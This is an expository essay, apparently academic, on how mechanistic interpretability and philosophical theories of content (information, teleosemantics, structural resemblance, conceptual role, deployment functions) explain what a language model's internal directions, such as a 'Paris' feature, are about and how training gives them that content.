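# How mechanistic interpretability explains what internal representations are about and how they came to be about it

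## What it means for an internal state to be about something

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain the behaviour of trained neural networks by their internal workings. Many of its findings are claims about what internal states represent, for example, that a pattern of activity in a language model represents the Golden Gate Bridge, or that a unit in an image classifier detects curves. No programmer put these meanings there. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". These claims raise a question that philosophers of mind have long asked about brains: what makes a physical state about one thing rather than another, or about anything at all?

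### From text to activations, and from errors to weights

A language model takes in a text and gives out a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Take the input "Paris is the capital of". The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, which is the same whatever words surround it. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer computes two updates and adds both to the list. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP) transforms the list at each position separately. So after layer number ℓ the list is

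h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention update + MLP update.

After the last layer, the model turns the list of numbers at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. "France" should be among the most probable tokens. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations. If a layer holds 4,000 numbers per token, its activation for each token is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and researchers mostly describe activations in these geometric terms.

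What a layer does to the list depends on its weights, numbers that stay the same from one input to the next once training is over. They start out random, and so the first predictions are worthless. Training improves them by way of a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction was. For language models it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If "France" got a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61; at 0.25 it would be about 1.39. The training program works out how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight went up slightly. These slopes together make up the gradient, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope:

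new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss.

The program only repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The loss compares a probability with a token, and the update is arithmetic on weights. Neither contains a term for the city of Paris, and nobody labels the intermediate activations.

Training does push models towards states that look meaningful, though. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a model that is trained on many descriptions of the same bridge, in many languages. The model predicts the text that follows better if all of those descriptions lead to a common internal state. They add that a model will never learn a distinction that does not improve its predictions. This is probably too strong, since a network with random weights already responds differently to different inputs before any training,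 but it seems right as a tendency.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish between the vehicle and the content of an internal state. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that does the representing, and the content is the object, property, relation or fact it represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory they depict is the content. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, brought the distinction to interpretability researchers because they use the word "feature" for both. In a 2020 paper that launched much of the field, Olah and colleagues wrote that weights connect features to one another, which can only be true of things inside a network. Elsewhere in the same paper they wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where "features" means things outside the network.

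In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) leaned towards the outside sense of "feature", with examples such as the colour red or a dog snout, but they also called curve detectors features. They considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property of the input that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind, though they conceded that it was slightly circular.

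Usage still varies. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, which makes it a vehicle. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, count "is written in French" as a feature, which makes it a content, and call the internal item a "feature direction". Even writers who use "feature" for something inside the network differ, with some meaning single neurons and others directions or parts of circuits. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. From here on, "feature" means a candidate vehicle, usually a direction, and never the property it stands for.

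Because a vehicle is distinct from its content, a researcher can be wrong about one without being wrong about the other. A researcher can find the right vehicle but mislabel its content, or can show from a model's answers that it distinguishes Paris from Lyon without knowing which part of the network makes the difference. There can also be more than one kind of vehicle. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory separates contents stored in the weights from contents of the activations that pass through the network. The weights may permanently store the fact that Paris is in France, while an activation that marks the current sentence as being about Paris is gone once the model has finished processing the text.

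### Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A direction in activation space is a list of numbers, as long as the activation. The projection, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, measures how far the activation lies along that direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent contents as directions, so an activation is roughly a weighted sum of directions, h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, where each x gives the strength of one feature on the current input. Much of the early support came from word embeddings, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Directions are also easy for a later layer to pick out, since it takes weighted sums anyway and needs only a single step. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version of the hypothesis, that some contents have such directions, but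 enough counterexamples to reject the claim that all do. They also warn that a direction that works may be one of several. If strengthening a direction makes a model refuse requests, for example, the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

Single neurons would be easier to study than directions, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network holds more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Only *n* directions can be at right angles to one another in *n* dimensions, but the number that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Shi and colleagues give a simple example. Let two properties each be present with probability *p*, independently, and store both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A readout that keeps h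 when it is positive recovers the first property, and one that keeps −h when that is positive recovers the second. They fail only if both properties are present and cancel out, which happens with probability *p*², or one input in ten thousand when *p* is 1%. A linear readout recovers at most half of the variance of either property, however rare they are. This way of storing properties therefore requires them to be sparse and the readout to be nonlinear, and small networks do learn to do this. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five properties in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the others; when each was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not establish it, because individual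 neurons will also respond to both of two features at right angles if the pair sits at 45 degrees to the neuron axes.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling such mixtures apart. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation h into a far longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds h as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary, with the entries of z as the amounts. The loss has two terms,

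(size of the rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the entries of z),

and a larger λ forces a sparser list. Only afterwards does someone, or an automated pipeline, look at the texts on which an entry is most active and give it a name. Nothing in the loss rewards a nameable result. The dictionaries are also less stable than one would like: according to Barez and colleagues, two runs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features. A general feature can also develop holes, as when one for words that begin with "s" stays silent on "short" because a separate feature for that word has taken over part of its direction. What a sparse autoencoder delivers, then, is a list of candidate vehicles with provisional labels.

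### A direction active on text about Paris

Suppose a researcher runs a sparse autoencoder on a language model and finds a direction onto which the model's activations project strongly for guidebooks to Paris, histories of the Commune and reports of strikes on the Métro. She labels the direction "Paris". The label leaves at least three questions open.

- Is the state a representation at all?
- What fixes its content?
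- How did it come to have that content?

Whether the direction is a representation depends partly on the sense of the word. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, observe that engineers use it for almost any internal encoding, whereas philosophers reserve it for states that play the right kind of role in a system. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, adopt the stricter use and define a representation as an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so to drive suitable behaviour. The record of when the direction is active doesn't show that it has this function. A model that predicts text well has to compress it, as Beckmann and Queloz point out, and efficient compression makes internal variables correlate with whatever produced the text. We should therefore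 expect something in the model to correlate with Paris, whether or not the model uses it to represent anything.

How the network acquired the direction is another separate question. Researchers might use saved copies of the network to find the week of training in which the direction appeared, and experiments on the data to identify the texts responsible, and still not know what the direction stands for. Some philosophers hold that a state's history helps to fix its content, but that is a substantive theory that needs an argument.

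Now for the content itself. The researcher's label suggests the city. The direction could equally stand for the word "Paris", or for contexts in which "France" is likely to follow. In ordinary text the three mostly go together, and it takes some contrivance to separate them:

| Text so far | About the city? | Contains the word? | "France" likely next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of | yes | yes | yes |
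| The Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of | yes | no | yes |
| In Paris the Louvre closes on | yes | yes | no |
| Paris was the son of Priam, king of | no | yes | no |
| Marseille is a port in the south of | no | no | yes |

The candidates differ in kind as well as in extent. An internal state could be about a city, which is in the world, a word, which is in the input, or a likely continuation, which concerns the model's own output. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes features that concern the input from features that serve intermediate processing, like the data structures of an ordinary program, but cautions that a network may not separate these roles.

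Contrasts like those in the table can rule out some candidates for what a state is about. Researchers at Anthropic used similar contrasts in 2024 to study the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the bridge under varied descriptions, in several languages and in images, and it reached its strongest activity only for that bridge, which counts against "bridge" or "famous landmark" as its content. Probes and interventions can rule out more candidates. But suppose the Paris direction behaves as a direction for the city should, except that it is also active on the sentence about Priam's son. It may stand for the city, in which case its activity on that sentence is an error. Or it may stand for "the French city or the Trojan prince", in which case there was no error. Both accounts fit the same record of when the direction is active. More text won't decide between them,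 because any further stray case can be added to the second account as another alternative.

This is the disjunction problem, which Landau and Keren take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In their version, a state that dogs normally cause also occurs when a horse stands in poor light, and causation alone cannot explain why the state means "dog" rather than "dog, or horse in poor light". The second difficulty they raise is that light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina also cause the state, so causation alone cannot explain why it is about the dog rather than these intermediate causes. For a language model, the ambiguity between the city and the word is of this second kind, because Paris affects the model only through people who wrote about it, and the tokens they wrote are always the nearer cause.

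If we accept the long disjunction as the state's content, the state can never be wrong, because whatever activates it becomes part of what it means. An account of content needs to allow for error. If the model goes on to place Priam's palace beside the Seine, the natural explanation is that it mistook the prince for the city, but the disjunctive reading rules this out by counting the state as correct. This reading also creates a practical problem. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on this subject, describes a hypothetical image model whose horse vector becomes active on a cow at night. A researcher who relies on correlations would record a polysemantic feature, when in fact the vector represents only horses and the model made a mistake. Superposition can also produce some activity where it doesn't belong, because directions overlap. A list of activating texts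 could look much the same whether the feature is polysemantic, the model made a mistake, or an overlapping direction interfered.

If a representation can be wrong, we also have to say what counts as an error, and the standard depends on what the representation is about. Activity on the sentence about the Louvre is correct if the direction stands for the city, but a false alarm if it stands for contexts in which "France" comes next. The same dialogue raises a difficult case: a model that continues a text with "the earth is flat" may be predicting that text very well, in which case only the people who read it would count the sentence as a mistake. The researcher's label cannot provide the standard, because the label is itself in dispute. Philosophers have looked for the standard in what a state was selected to do and in how the rest of the system uses it.

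## Philosophical theories of what fixes content

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces most philosophical theories of content to a principle about information, a principle about use, or both. According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, so we look at its causes to find its content. According to the use principle, a state represents whatever the processing and behaviour it drives are directed at, so we look at its effects. Interpretability researchers rely on the information principle when they name a unit after the inputs that activate it, and on the use principle when they amplify the unit to see whether the model starts talking about, say, cats. Chalmers thinks the information principle works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy. The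 use principle handles those concepts better, but it often leaves the content undecided.

A theorist can apply either principle to the system as it is now or to the history that formed it, and this choice determines the role of training. On theories that apply it to the history, the way a state was acquired is part of what makes it about Paris, just as a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. On theories that apply it to the present system, training did produce the content, but anything else that produced the same network would have produced the same content.

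### Correlations and causes

The simplest information theory identifies content with correlation. As Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines it, an item *a* in state F carries correlational information about *b* being in state G if and only if

P(*b* is G | *a* is F) ≠ P(*b* is G).

Fred Dretske applied information theory to mental content in 1981. Smoke at the windows, for example, carries information about a fire in the house. The Paris direction looks like a good case for this approach, since activity along it makes it more likely that the text is about Paris.

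The activity also makes many other things more likely. We can't pick the strongest correlation, because, as Shea points out, a neural state usually correlates best with other neural states. The Paris direction will likewise correlate best with activations a layer earlier. We can't ignore weak correlations either, since an animal's survival may depend on responding to a faint sign of a predator. Disjunctions are a further problem. Suppose the direction is active on 1,000 passages, of which 960 concern the city and 10 the Trojan prince. Given activity, the probability of "the city" is 0.96, and that of "the city or the prince" is 0.97. Adding an alternative never lowers the probability, so a theory that picks the most probable content will always favour the longer list and can't count any activity as a misrepresentation. Training has no special status in such a theory, because only present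 correlations matter.

Dretske's early solution was to count only the correlations that hold during a learning period. A teacher makes sure that the learner's state occurs only with dogs, and if a horse sets it off later, that is an error. Jerry Fodor objected that a horse in poor light would have set the state off during the learning period too, had one turned up. The problem is worse for language models, because their training text very probably includes the *Iliad*, so the learning period already contains the stray examples. In 1988 Dretske tied content to reward. An animal reaches to the right when a light comes on, finds a peanut, and goes on reaching. The light carried the information that a peanut was on the right. That information explains why the habit took hold, so it becomes the content of the new internal state. Content of this kind explains why a system is wired as it is, and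 the learning history is part of the explanation. But Dretske's account covers only learning by reward, whereas a language model in training is given the right answer every time.

Fodor wanted a theory of content that makes no use of history, so he proposed looking at how causal links depend on one another. Suppose dogs cause a state, and horses in poor light also cause it, but only because dogs do. If the link from dogs were broken, the link from horses would break too, but not the other way round. The content is whatever has the link on which the others depend, which here is dogs. This would make the direction's activity on Priam's son an error, provided that the prince activates it only because the city shares his name. The case of the word "Paris" is less clear. Many passages about the city activate the direction through the word, which makes the link from the city look like the dependent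 one. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower that never name the city are some evidence against that. Researchers could try to settle the question in a network by editing the weights that carry one link and checking whether the other survives. Fodor's test ignores how the links were formed, so on his theory training causes the links but does not help fix the content.

### Functions from selection

*Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines these theories as ones on which content depends at least partly on functions. A function here is something a thing is supposed to do and can fail to do. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood, because hearts exist today as a result of ancestral hearts having pumped it. If internal states have functions, those functions provide a standard by which the states can be in error.

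In Ruth Millikan's version, as Shea presents it, a producer makes a signal and a consumer acts on it. Honeybees that have found nectar dance in the hive, and other bees fly off in a direction and for a distance that match the dance. Two seconds of vertical waggling might send them 400 metres towards the sun. That response helped ancestral colonies survive when there was nectar at that spot, so the dance means that there is nectar there. Gravity also had to stay constant, but Millikan takes the least detailed explanation of the response to that particular dance, which need not mention gravity. A signal could be wrong most of the time and keep its meaning, because the condition that fixes the meaning doesn't have to be common. Similarly, few sperm ever fertilise an ovum, although selection favoured them for doing so.

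Karen Neander gave more weight to the producer. A frog's visual system responds to anything small, dark and moving, and the frog snaps at it. Millikan holds that the frog's internal state is about food, because only food benefited ancestral frogs. Neander holds that it is about something small, dark and moving, because selection shaped the visual system to respond to that. A similar question arises for the Paris direction if gradient descent counts as selection. If the later layers are the consumer, the direction is about the city, because activity along it makes them raise the probability of "Seine" and "Louvre", which lowered the loss when the text was about the city. In the sentence about Priam's son, this would have raised the loss, so the activity there is a misrepresentation. If content depends instead on what training shaped the earlier layers to respond to, the word "Paris" and its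 usual companions are a much stronger candidate for what the direction is about. Both accounts make training part of what gives the state its content.

This theory is difficult to apply to networks. Shea doubts that anyone can identify the consumers in a brain, where connections run forwards, backwards and sideways. A transformer raises a similar problem, since every later layer can read the same running list of numbers. General-purpose learning also makes content hard to pin down. A listener who has learned the song of a loon might be tracking loons in general, one particular loon, or just a pattern of sound. If the learning mechanism evolved only to find patterns, its function doesn't settle which. The question of whether a representation is about the city or the word looks much the same. Gradient descent is also an odd sort of selection, because it keeps adjusting one set of weights and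 has no population of competing variants. That is one reason to describe learning as stabilising a behaviour, as Shea does.

Even if teleosemantics is right about content, it doesn't explain how representation starts. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that selection can fix what a state is about only if something downstream already uses the state in an organised way, which the theory assumes without explaining. So someone could accept that the training history fixes the content of the Paris direction and still not know how the later layers came to use it.

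### Shea's task functions

Shea also appeals to functions, but he requires neither dedicated consumers nor evolution. On his account, internal states have content when they stand in useful relations to the world and the processing that links them amounts to an algorithm for performing a task function. A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly, roughly meaning from many starting points and despite disturbances. The outcome must also have become established through natural selection, learning from feedback, contributing to an organism's survival, or deliberate design.

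His main illustration is a simple machine that moves along a line and recharges at a power source. One internal register, *r*, rises with the machine's position. Another, *t*, starts out random, and the first successful recharge fixes its value. The machine computes

δ = *t* − *r*

and drives its wheels according to δ, so that it stops when δ is zero. Say the power source is at 7 and *r* normally equals the position. A machine at 2 has δ = 5 and moves forward, and one at 9 has δ = −2 and moves back. Now let noise add 2 to *r*. The machine stops at 5, short of the power source, because its register has the value for 7. Shea would say that *r* misrepresents the machine's position, and that this explains the failure.

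Shea assigns *r* the content that most directly explains the machine's success, which is position. *r* also correlates with activity in the machine's sensor and, if a lamp stands at one end of the bench, with brightness. Either correlation could help explain how the machine reaches the power source, but only together with the fact that sensor activity or brightness varies with position. Some indeterminacy remains, because *t* could be about the location of a power source or of a place worth reaching. Shea accepts this for such a simple machine.

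The correlation must also hold in new cases for the same reason it held in old ones. Shea imagines a shade of green that indicates bacteria in meat and, by coincidence, toxins in leaves. Someone who got ill from green meat and then avoided green leaves would be right by accident. This restriction seems important for neural networks, because a correlation found in the training text may hold for a different reason in later use, or not hold at all.

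In a language model, the obvious candidate for a task function is giving a high probability to the token that actually comes next, which learning from feedback has stabilised. Shea thinks that accounts of this kind apply to deep neural networks. What the Paris direction represents then depends on which of its correlations best explains the model's success. Its correlation with the word "Paris" can't explain success on a sentence that mentions only the Eiffel Tower, and its correlation with "France" coming next can't explain why the model also raises the probability of "Seine" in other places. If the later layers use the direction in all these cases, the best explanation is its correlation with the text being about the city. However, directness may also count against the city, because knowing that a text is about Paris helps with prediction only insofar as such texts contain certain words.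 Philosophers disagree about whether training on text can give a model representations of things other than words; Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that it may in limited domains.

Misrepresentation can occur without any malfunction. Learning can favour a state that is active too often if false alarms do little harm. If 99 out of 100 sentences containing "Paris" concern the city, a model may do best on average by activating the direction as soon as the word appears and correcting it at later tokens. The direction's activity on "Paris was the son of" would then be false, even though training produced exactly this response.

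### Maps and their use

A map represents by its layout, and some philosophers think internal states can do so as well. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie's definition, which Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, adopt, is that one system resembles another structurally when physical relations among the parts of the first preserve some of the organisation among the parts of the second. In the simplest case there is a mapping *f* from internal states to things in the world such that

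*a* stands in relation R to *b* exactly when *f*(*a*) stands in relation S to *f*(*b*).

For the directions representing Paris, Lyon and Marseille, R might be a comparison of the angles between the directions, and S a comparison of the distances between the cities. On this view, the Paris direction is about Paris because of its position relative to the other directions, and it would have no content on its own.

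Resemblance alone is too easy to find. Any three distinct states can be paired with any three cities, and for any relation S between the cities, a relation R can be defined to hold between two states exactly when S holds between their cities. The correspondence is then perfect. O'Brien and Opie require R to be a physical relation, which excludes the most artificial cases but still leaves a great many. Lee and Calder therefore add three conditions. The correspondence must guide the system's behaviour. The system must be able to use the structure offline, as a rat does when it plans a route before setting out. It must also be able to detect a mismatch and update. They offer this as one way of being a representation and leave room for others.

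For the Paris direction, the most important condition is that it guides behaviour. A model might answer "Is Lyon nearer to Paris or to Marseille?" by comparing the positions of the three cities' directions, in which case it uses them as a map. A model that had memorised the answer wouldn't be using them as a map, though its directions might still be arranged like the cities in France just because people tend to mention neighbouring cities together. The condition about error is harder to apply, since a trained model can correct itself within a text but can't repair the map.

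Robert Cummins, who defended a resemblance theory, distinguished what a representation depicts from the target to which the system applies it. Someone who uses a good map of Lyon to walk around Paris has applied a good representation to the wrong target. On this view, a model that treats Paris, Priam's son, as the city makes the same mistake. Resemblance does not depend on how it arose, so for Cummins training would be only its cause. Shea also counts structural correspondence as a source of content, but only when a system exploits it in performing a task function, so for him training history matters to content.

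### Roles and interpretation

According to conceptual-role theories, a state gets its content from its role in reasoning, which consists of what leads a thinker to it and what the thinker concludes from it. For example, seeing a brown furry shape leads to the thought of a dog, which leads to the thought that it might bite. On this view, the Paris direction is about the city if mentions of the Louvre activate it and it then activates representations of France and the Seine.

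But the mention of Priam's son leads to it too. If every transition counts towards the content, that one does as well, so it can't be a mistake. Holism is another problem, because a change to any transition changes every content in the system. Each step of training alters a large part of the weights, so no two checkpoints (copies of the network saved at different moments of training) would have any content in common, and it would make no sense to ask when the model first represented Paris. The usual remedy is to look for a privileged set of transitions that fix the content, so that the others can be mistaken. Shea reports little success with this, except perhaps for logical words such as "and".

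Interpretivists start from the whole system. David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter only Karl's behaviour. Daniel Dennett argued that attributing beliefs and desires picks up real patterns that a physical description would miss. For example, we can use a colleague's beliefs and desires to predict that she will be at a café in Canberra at ten in the morning three months from now, which nobody could do by following her particles. Interpretivists can explain error easily enough. If a model that is otherwise good at geography makes a mistake about Priam's son Paris, the best overall interpretation is that it has confused him with the city.

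Interpretivism doesn't require a separate internal state for each belief, so it doesn't determine what, if anything, the direction itself represents. This is a serious gap for mechanistic interpretability. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect a theory of content for neural networks to identify the vehicles of content and help predict what happens when researchers intervene on them. Chalmers's computational version of interpretivism comes closer, since his interpreter can use the network's weights, activations and history as well as its outputs.

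### A network with no past

One way to see which theories treat training as part of content is to suppose that chance produced the weights of a trained network.

| What fixes content | Role of training | The same weights, produced by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Present correlations, or Fodor's dependence between causal links | cause only | same content |
| Dretske's learning history | part of content | no content |
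| Functions from selection (Millikan, Neander) | part of content | no content |
| Shea's task functions | part of content, unless the task comes from design | no content until something establishes a task |
| Structural resemblance alone | cause only | same content |
| Conceptual role, or Dennett's patterns of behaviour | cause only | same content |

This is a version of Davidson's Swampman, an imaginary molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person that forms when lightning strikes a swamp. He talks and behaves like the original, but he has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything. Critics of teleosemantics find it absurd to deny that he has thoughts. Landau and Keren observe that a theory that requires evolution would have trouble with any language model, since none has evolved. But trained models do have a learning history, so a network without one is a closer analogue to Swampman.

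A random number generator could, with extremely low probability, produce a file identical to the weights of a trained model. The two models would assign the same probabilities to every text, any probe trained on one would work on the other, and every edit would have the same effect on both. Yet if content requires selection, only the trained model has a state about Paris. The philosopher Rosa Cao makes the related complaint that historical accounts fit poorly with the practice of psychologists and neuroscientists, who posit representations freely.

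Millikan answers that generalisations about people hold because people share a history, and Swampman is outside that group. Shea finds this incomplete because some generalisations do apply to Swampman, who would fall off a cliff just as we would, and Millikan hasn't explained why those about content should be different. David Papineau replies that our explanations are suited to the actual world, which contains no swamp creatures. This reply seems weaker for networks, because people do write the weights of small networks by hand, without any training.

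Shea's own reply starts from the idea that we use content to explain success and failure, success by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation. He asks us to imagine two newly formed swamp systems. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches slightly to one side, so that the objects glance off its hand. An accident then alters Catcher so that it behaves like Misser. If a system's only standard is what it reliably does, we have to say that Catcher is now succeeding at something new, not that it has begun to fail. A language model could be altered in the same way by reversing the sign of all its output scores, after which it would reliably give the lowest probabilities to the tokens that used to get the highest. We might call that failure, but by Shea's argument nothing about a network with no past makes prediction its task, so nothing makes the reversed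 behaviour a fault.

So he accepts that a swamp system has no content at first, but he thinks this matters little because the lack is temporary. Once the system interacts with the world and learns from feedback, some of its behaviour becomes established because of its effects, and there are successes and failures to explain. He also restricts the claim to simple internal processes of the kind cognitive scientists study. Conscious thoughts may be different, and he allows that a swamp human might have them from the start.

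I find the argument about success persuasive, but the assurance that content soon follows does not apply well to language models. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, so its duplicate could answer questions about Paris for years without learning anything from the answers. Surviving because it was useful wouldn't give it content either, since Shea counts persistence only for organisms. It would never get content from its own history unless someone trained it further, or selected it over other models and copied it.

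Someone who writes a network's weights by hand has a task in mind. Shea's definition of task functions includes deliberate design, so a hand-written network that performs its task robustly has a task function before it processes any text. But he sets such cases aside in his main theory because he wants to explain where content comes from, and a designer's intentions depend on the designer's own mental states. The content of a hand-written network would come from people, much as the meaning of a written word does.

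### Deployment functions

A 2026 proposal, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, accepts this dependence on people. A thing's etiological function comes from its causal history. The proposal replaces etiological functions with deployment functions, where an AI system has the function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if it was trained to predict text.

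It is harder to see how this applies to a system's parts, because engineers don't know what the Paris direction does and so can hardly intend it to do anything. On this proposal, a component has the function F if it contributes to the function of the whole system by doing F. Roman concrete, for example, is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans had no conception of these structures, but they intended the concrete to withstand the sea, and the minerals contributed to this by forming the plates. Forming plates was therefore the minerals' function. Likewise, if the Paris direction helps a chatbot answer questions by carrying information about the city, then carrying that information is its function, and it misrepresents when it fails to do so.

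I think the concrete shows that an intention about a whole can give functions to parts that nobody knows about. It is a weaker argument against the view that functions come from history. If builders kept to a recipe because earlier harbours had lasted, selection also gave the plates a function, and both theories give the same answer. The first batch had no such history, but it was poured in the hope that it would withstand the sea. It seems natural to say that its plates already had a function, which favours the proposal, although Shea could say much the same by appeal to design.

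Having a function is also not enough to give something a particular content. The minerals have the function of forming plates, but they don't represent anything. The direction contributes by carrying information, and we still have to say whether that information is about the city, the word, or the likelihood of "France". An intention to answer questions correctly determines which answers are successes, but not which of several correlations explains them, so the proposal still needs something like Shea's rule about directness.

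Its best argument is that researchers want interpretability to help them predict failures and reduce harmful behaviour in the tasks people now use a model for, which may differ from the training task. For example, "the earth is flat" can be a good prediction and still be a failure in a chatbot that is supposed to give facts. Judged by the chatbot's deployment function, the sentence is a failure whatever training rewarded, but on an account based on training history, it is a failure only if later training or a designer's intention made truthful answers part of the task.

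If a representation's content depends on how it is used, the content can change when the use does. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) considers the bent metal strip in a thermostat, which has the function of measuring temperature because someone put it there for that purpose. If we use the strip for something else, it seems to lose that function. Similarly, suppose a travel company uses a language model to answer questions about Paris, a linguist uses a copy of it to find the word "Paris" in old books, and both uses rely on the same direction. The direction is about the city for the company and about the word for the linguist, so its activity on a mention of Paris, the son of Priam, is an error in the company's use but correct in the linguist's. If the company closes and the linguist takes over its copy, the content of the direction in that copy changes even though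 the network itself stays the same.

This doesn't refute the theory, because historical theories also allow identical networks to differ in content, and a word can change its meaning while keeping its spelling. A new use changes the content only when it depends on a different correlation. If a geography teacher takes over the company's model to set quizzes, the direction still contributes by carrying information about the city. Even a propagandist who wants false answers about Paris may depend on a state that tracks the true ones.

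Still, the change of owner limits what this kind of content can explain. The weights, and the training that shaped them, explain why the direction becomes active when the text mentions Priam's son and why the later layers respond by making "Seine" more likely. This explanation is the same for the company and the linguist. Their purposes determine only whether the activity counts as a mistake.

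## Whether training on text yields content about the world or only about words

To say that the Paris direction is about the city, we have to assume that a language model can have states about cities at all. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known reason for doubting this in 2020, with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on different desert islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns and remembers which signals tend to occur in which contexts. Then it cuts the cable and answers one castaway as the other probably would have. The replies look sensible. But the octopus has never encountered a coconut and can't connect the signal for "coconut" with the thing, so it seems wrong to say that its replies are about coconuts.

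### From the octopus to the model

Bender and Koller asked whether language models understand language. Williams thinks their story raises much the same difficulty for internal representations (*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, 2025). Applied to representations, the argument could go as follows.

1. A text-only model receives, produces and learns from nothing but text.
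2. A state can be about something outside text only if the system has a suitable causal or informational relation to that thing.
3. Text alone gives a system no such relation to anything outside text.
4. So no state of a text-only model is about anything outside text.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would give itself away when asked about objects it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in *The Vector Grounding Problem* Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story without the prediction, and their castaways may never notice the switch. The argument is then harder to answer because good performance no longer counts against it. Even if the castaway follows the octopus's instructions and the catapult works, perhaps only the castaway's reading connected the instructions with coconuts.

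The vector grounding problem takes its name from Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem of 1990. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese using only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more unfamiliar characters. A language model's vectors likewise seem to lead only to other vectors, and the problem is how they could be about anything in the world without a person to interpret them. A photocopy of a letter doesn't raise this problem, because its meaning comes from the letter's author. Language models mostly write sentences that nobody has written before, so there is no author whose meaning they could simply pass on.

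Harnad's own solution was to connect symbols with sensory representations, for example the word "football" with the look of a pitch and the feel of a kick. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this only connects one representation with another, and we can still ask what makes the sensory one about anything. They make the same objection to connecting a word with its definition, with an entry in a database, or with what two speakers take for granted in a conversation. Logical words like "and" may be an exception, since their meaning may be nothing more than their role in reasoning. For other words, we need a connection between the representation and the thing itself.

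According to the version published in 2026, a state has this connection to a thing if it meets two conditions from teleosemantics. It must stand in the right causal and informational relations to the thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

### Information at second hand

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text reflects the world its writers live in. Words for things that go together tend to occur together, and word order can follow the order of events, as in Caesar's "veni, vidi, vici". A model trained on text therefore extends a chain of testimony that starts with people's dealings with the things themselves.

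The octopus's cable can serve as an example. Suppose a castaway has a coconut within reach on one day in ten. She mentions coconuts on 30% of those days and on 20% of the others. The word then occurs on 21% of all days (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2), and the probability that she has a coconut within reach, given that she mentions one, is

0.03 / 0.21 ≈ 0.14,

up from 0.10. By Shea's definition of correlational information, the signal carries information about coconuts, and so does any state of the octopus that responds to the signal.

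Williams sees a serious obstacle here. We often talk about things that are absent, past, merely possible or fictional, so a word can be poor evidence that the thing is present. The rise in probability from 10% to 14% is small. But text is much better evidence for general facts than for what is near the writer. Even when people write about imaginary coconuts, the coconuts mostly grow on palm trees and fall downwards. So if any change in probability is enough, text does seem to give a system an informational relation to the world.

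However, this is true of the octopus as well as the model. Anyone who still thinks the octopus doesn't represent coconuts must think it lacks something besides information. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that information isn't enough, so they add a condition about function.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also compare models with people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, yet we can think about it. We also acquire notions like democracy from other people. This shows that a thinker doesn't need direct contact with everything it represents, but not that it could do without direct contact altogether. Someone who reads about uranium already knows from experience what a metal is and what heaviness feels like. In a 2026 post about their article, they accept that models differ substantially from biological thinkers because they depend completely on human reports.

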